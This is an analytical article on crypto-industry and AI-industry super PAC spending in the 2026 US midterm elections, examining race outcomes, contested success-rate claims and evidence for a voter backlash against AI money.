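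The cryptocurrency groups took bigger risks. On election night, White's tracker showed that the two industries' super PACs had spent $112 million on the general election, including $92.4 million in competitive races. Cryptocurrency groups spent about $77 million of that on two Senate races, in Ohio and Nebraska.

### Who won?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from Republicans, according to the Associated Press count (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). NBC projected at least 258 Democratic House seats, which would be the party's largest total since 1993 (Friedman, 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*).

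In Ohio, Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate even though the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to defeat him, the most it has ever spent on one race. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) divides the sum into more than $40 million supporting the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, and $24 million opposing Brown. When Brown lost in 2024, after the industry had spent less against him, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate." The national mood changed a great deal between the two elections, and it probably mattered more than the advertising both times.

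In South Carolina, Democrat Annie Andrews beat Republican Darline Graham by 51.1 percent to 46.7 percent. Graham had more AI money behind her than any other candidate in a close November race. Andrews attacked her over that support and nicknamed her "Data Center Darline," Sataua reported.

Reports differ on how much Graham received. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives nearly $4.1 million, while Sataua gives $4.8 million, citing White's tracker. Sataua's figure combines the spending of American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, with that of Building the Future, a super PAC that supports data centers. White's lower figure probably leaves out some or all of Building the Future's money. An earlier cutoff date is a less likely explanation, because *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reported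 $4.5 million five days before White's article. Some of the money went to Graham's primary runoff, so reports that called it the "biggest general election bet" exaggerated slightly.

In Nebraska, Republican Senator Pete Ricketts beat the independent Dan Osborn by 50.3 percent to 43.7, after Fairshake's network spent about $13.5 million against Osborn. This is Fairshake's best evidence that its money worked. Osborn had lost the race for the state's other Senate seat by almost the same margin in 2024, so he gained nothing from a national swing that carried Democrats to victory in Kansas. But he was not running as a Democrat, and Ricketts, a former governor, may have been a stronger opponent than the one he faced in 2024.

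Fairshake lost one of its most useful allies in the House when Democrat Mitchell Berman unseated Bryan Steil in Wisconsin's 1st district. Steil chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets, and cryptocurrency groups had spent $1.9 million trying to keep him in office.

On 4 November, White still listed four of the races with AI or cryptocurrency money as too close to call. The industries' candidates have since lost two of them. Republican Aaron Flint, backed by American Mission, conceded Montana's 1st district to Sam Forstag, and Republican Bill Huizenga, backed by Fairshake, lost Michigan's 4th. The comparisons below leave out the other two, Arizona's 1st and California's 34th.

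### How can 92 percent and 56 percent both be right?

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of the 93 races it entered, or 92 percent. White grouped the races by how close they were expected to be and got very different results.

| What the rate covers | Fairshake's record |
|---|---|
| All races, by Fairshake's count | 86 of 93 (92%) |
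| Races where its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, by White's count | 74 of 74 (100%) |
| Competitive races, by White's count | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Competitive general election races only, by White's count | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Money spent on the winning side, by White's count | About half of $154.5 million |

White's two main rows add up to 84 wins in 92 races, one race and two wins short of Fairshake's total. Her data included a few contests without a final result and a candidate who won a primary and then left the race. If Fairshake counted one of these as a win and White left it out, that would explain the extra race and one of the wins. The other win would have to come from a race they scored differently, perhaps one in which Fairshake's candidate won the primary and lost in November. The gap is too small to matter, and Fairshake's overall success rate was still 91 percent by White's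 count.

The trouble with the 92 percent is that most of it came from choosing favorites. Suppose that Fairshake's money had no effect at all, that favorites win 97 percent of the time, and that the network's side wins half of all competitive races. It would then expect to win

0.97 × 74 + 0.5 × 18 ≈ 81 of 92 races, or 88 percent.

It won 84, only three more than that. The 97 percent is an assumption, but any reasonable figure for safe and likely seats gives a similar answer.

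Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase, endorsed equally safe candidates in 2024. Forecasters gave 27 of its 39 picks at least a 90 percent chance of winning, and 32 of the 39 were incumbents.

Counting money instead of races has the opposite problem, because campaign groups spend the most where their allies are in trouble. Their money therefore tends to go to candidates who lose, even if it helps them. White counts $58.6 million spent on the three competitive general election races that Fairshake lost, most of it in Ohio. Excluding those races, about 80 percent of the network's money went to the winning side. Neither the 92 percent figure nor "about half" measures the effect of the advertising.

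Lang and Price (2026) give a sixth version of the record in *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*, with 29 wins in 34 general election races and several still uncalled. Three of the six House candidates on whom Fairshake had spent at least $1 million had won by then.

### How did the two AI networks do?

Leading the Future could also advertise a high success rate because it backed many favorites in safe seats. Both it and the Public First network did much worse in closer races.

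| Race | Leading the Future | Public First network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | For Graham (R), $4.1 million to $4.8 million, partly from Building the Future | | Andrews (D) won by 4.4 points |
| Montana 1st | For Flint (R), $590,000 | | Forstag (D) led by 5.8 points when Flint conceded |
| North Carolina 1st | For Laurie Buckhout (R), $509,000 in the primary | | Don Davis (D) led by 3.3 points when Buckhout conceded |
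| Florida 25th | For Jared Moskowitz (D), $260,000 | For Scott Singer (R), $857,000 | Moskowitz won by 5.1 points |
| Nebraska Senate | | For Ricketts (R), about $270,000 | Ricketts won by 6.6 points |
| Colorado 8th | | Against Gabe Evans (R), $600,000 | Manny Rutinel (D) won |
| Alabama 2nd | | For Rhett Marques (R), $960,000 in the primary | Shomari Figures (D) won |

In these seven races, Leading the Future's side won one of four, and the Public First network's side won two of four. About 95 percent of Leading the Future's spending and two-thirds of the Public First network's went to the losing side. Those percentages come from very few races, and Graham accounts for most of Leading the Future's figure.

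A candidate's party predicts the results better than which network was helping. Democrats helped by either network won both of their races, while Republicans helped by either won one of six. If voters had been punishing support for light AI rules, Singer should have had an advantage over Moskowitz, because his help came from the network that wants stricter rules, but he lost.

The Colorado result is the Public First network's most useful win. Rutinel sponsored the state's 2024 AI Act, and You Can Push Back, the super PAC that had also supported Alex Bores, spent $977,000 on his primary. But Evans had won the seat by less than 1 point in 2024, so almost any Democrat would probably have beaten him this time.

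White's combined totals need careful interpretation for the same reason. They treat two AI networks that want different laws as one industry. In the first 12 competitive races called, she counts nine losses for "the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs", with $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. She counts Colorado as a win, although she notes that the other AI super PACs probably didn't celebrate it.

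### Did voters punish AI money?

Several writers saw a backlash against AI in the November results. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote that anger over data centers helped Democrats win, while super PACs that want faster AI development struggled. *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an opinion article in In These Times, made a stronger claim, since money backfires only if a candidate would have done better without it. White, who had been unsure after the primaries whether there was a backlash, thought November brought "a clearer answer."

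It is not entirely clear what the results prove, because Republicans were losing nearly everywhere. *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (Zimmermann, 2026) attributed the results to a rejection of Trump's agenda, which the Iran war and rising costs had undermined. That explanation doesn't depend on voters knowing who paid for an advertisement.

The seven Senate seats that Republicans lost show the problem, because Republicans lost some with AI money, some with only cryptocurrency money and one apparently with neither. White lists AI money supporting the Republican in South Carolina, Maine, Iowa and Kansas. She lists only cryptocurrency money in Texas and Ohio, and North Carolina isn't on her list of competitive races with either kind. The amounts ranged from millions of dollars in South Carolina to $81,000 in Kansas, which is too little for many voters to have noticed.

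The groups' choice of candidates exposed them to this swing. By Rouhandeh's count, groups that favor rapid AI development had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats by late October. AI-skeptic groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats. If Republicans had had a good year, the same spending would have made the industry look powerful and its critics look weak.

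#### Comparing margins

A better test is whether the candidates with AI support did worse than similar candidates without it. A rough way to check is to compare each result with the 2024 presidential vote in the same place. Trump carried South Carolina by about 18 points, and Andrews won by 4.4, so the margin moved about 22 points toward the Democrats.

The Bench, a group that supports Democratic candidates, published similar figures for some of its winning candidates in *RE* (2026), apparently also measured against the presidential vote.

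| Race | AI money supporting the Republican | Swing to the Democrat since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Senate | None listed by White | 25.5 points |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million | About 22 points |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 | 21.0 points |

Graham's result looks fairly ordinary compared with the other races. The swing against her was about the same as in Kansas, where AI groups spent at most a fiftieth as much, and smaller than in Texas.

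However, The Bench had an incentive to publish its most impressive results, so the typical swing was probably smaller. In South Carolina's 1st congressional district, the swing to the Democrat was 14.1 points, about 8 less than the swing to Andrews. Graham may have lost some of those 8 points because of the nickname "Data Center Darline," but they could also reflect the quality of the candidates or differences between the district and the rest of the state. Even if the nickname worked, it would be hard to tell whether voters objected to the AI industry's money or to the data centers themselves. *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Andrews said in her victory speech that local people should make decisions about their communities, not "the billionaires or data center companies."

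A researcher could also compare the actual margin in each race with the forecast, and see whether candidates with AI support fell further short of their forecasts than others in their party. The comparison has to be within a party because in a wave, most forecasts for the losing party miss in the same direction. The forecasts would also have to predate the advertising. A forecast from late October already reflects any support that a candidate has lost in the polls because of a backlash, so a candidate could match it and still have lost votes to one.

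Even this test could miss a modest effect. Suppose that, after allowing for the national swing, a typical result differs from the forecast by 6 points of margin. The average political ad in the 2016 experiments moved voting intentions by 0.7 points, which would change the margin by about 1.4. To distinguish an effect of that size from chance, the researcher would need roughly

(1.96 × 6 / 1.4)² ≈ 71 races.

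AI super PACs spent money on 68 House and Senate seats during the cycle, many of them only in the primary. The table above includes only four Leading the Future candidates, so an effect would have to be about 6 points to stand out. November's results therefore don't rule out a small backlash or a small benefit.

Safe seats would be useful in such a study, even though they make success rates misleading. An incumbent who expected to win by 30 points and won by 25 counts as a success for the super PAC, but the 5-point shortfall could be evidence of a backlash.

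#### Races where voters heard about AI

The most relevant races are those in which someone told voters where a candidate stood on AI, since most ads by the two large networks avoided the subject. Guardrails Alliance, which supports stricter rules, ran ads about AI in Arizona, Montana, North Carolina and California. In North Carolina's 1st district, it spent $612,000 opposing Buckhout, more than Leading the Future had spent helping her win the primary. Buckhout lost, as did Flint in Montana.

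These losses fit the theory that AI support hurts candidates once voters hear about it. But Democrats were winning similar seats without such ads, and Buckhout was challenging an incumbent Democrat in a good year for his party. Guardrails Alliance also advertised against some Democrats. Contests between two Democrats would be a cleaner test, because neither candidate would benefit from the national swing.

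### What did the groups conclude?

Leading the Future lost its most expensive competitive race, and many friendly Republicans will not be in the next Congress. The Public First network called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." But the network also lost in Florida and Alabama, where it had supported Republicans. By the standard it applied to Leading the Future, voters also rejected candidates backed by supporters of AI safeguards.

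Fairshake emphasized Nebraska and said much less about Ohio. Its spokesman, Geoff Vetter, said the group was proud to have helped Ricketts "weather the waves of a hard-fought cycle." Blaming the national mood for losses is reasonable, but Fairshake had not credited that mood for its success in 2024, when it favored the group's preferred candidate in Ohio.

*OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) reported on 5 October that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said AI political spending was not working. That was a month before the general election, so his remark can't be evidence about how people voted in November. A few days earlier, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes the phrase "so much of a distraction."

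Leading the Future's view is easier to infer from its spending. It finished with just over $20 million unspent while Graham and Flint were losing by 4 to 6 points, so it could have bought more advertising if it had believed that would save them. It may have thought that neither could win, or that more AI money would only give their opponents more material. It may also have been saving for the next campaign.

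Both industries can start the 2028 cycle with money left over. The cryptocurrency super PACs had roughly $90 million left after raising about $260 million and spending about $170 million. Curi expected the AI factions to claim victories, explain away losses and draw lessons for 2028. Without another large gift from Brockman, Leading the Future would depend even more on Andreessen Horowitz, its only other large disclosed donor.

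Whether legislators still fear that money depends on how they interpret Ohio. White argues that much of Fairshake's influence came from lawmakers' fear of it, and that they now have much less reason to be afraid. That seems right for well-known politicians in a good year for their party. Brown had already served three terms in the Senate and had a national wave behind him. His example might not do much to reassure a first-term representative facing even a tenth of the $64 million in a closely divided year.
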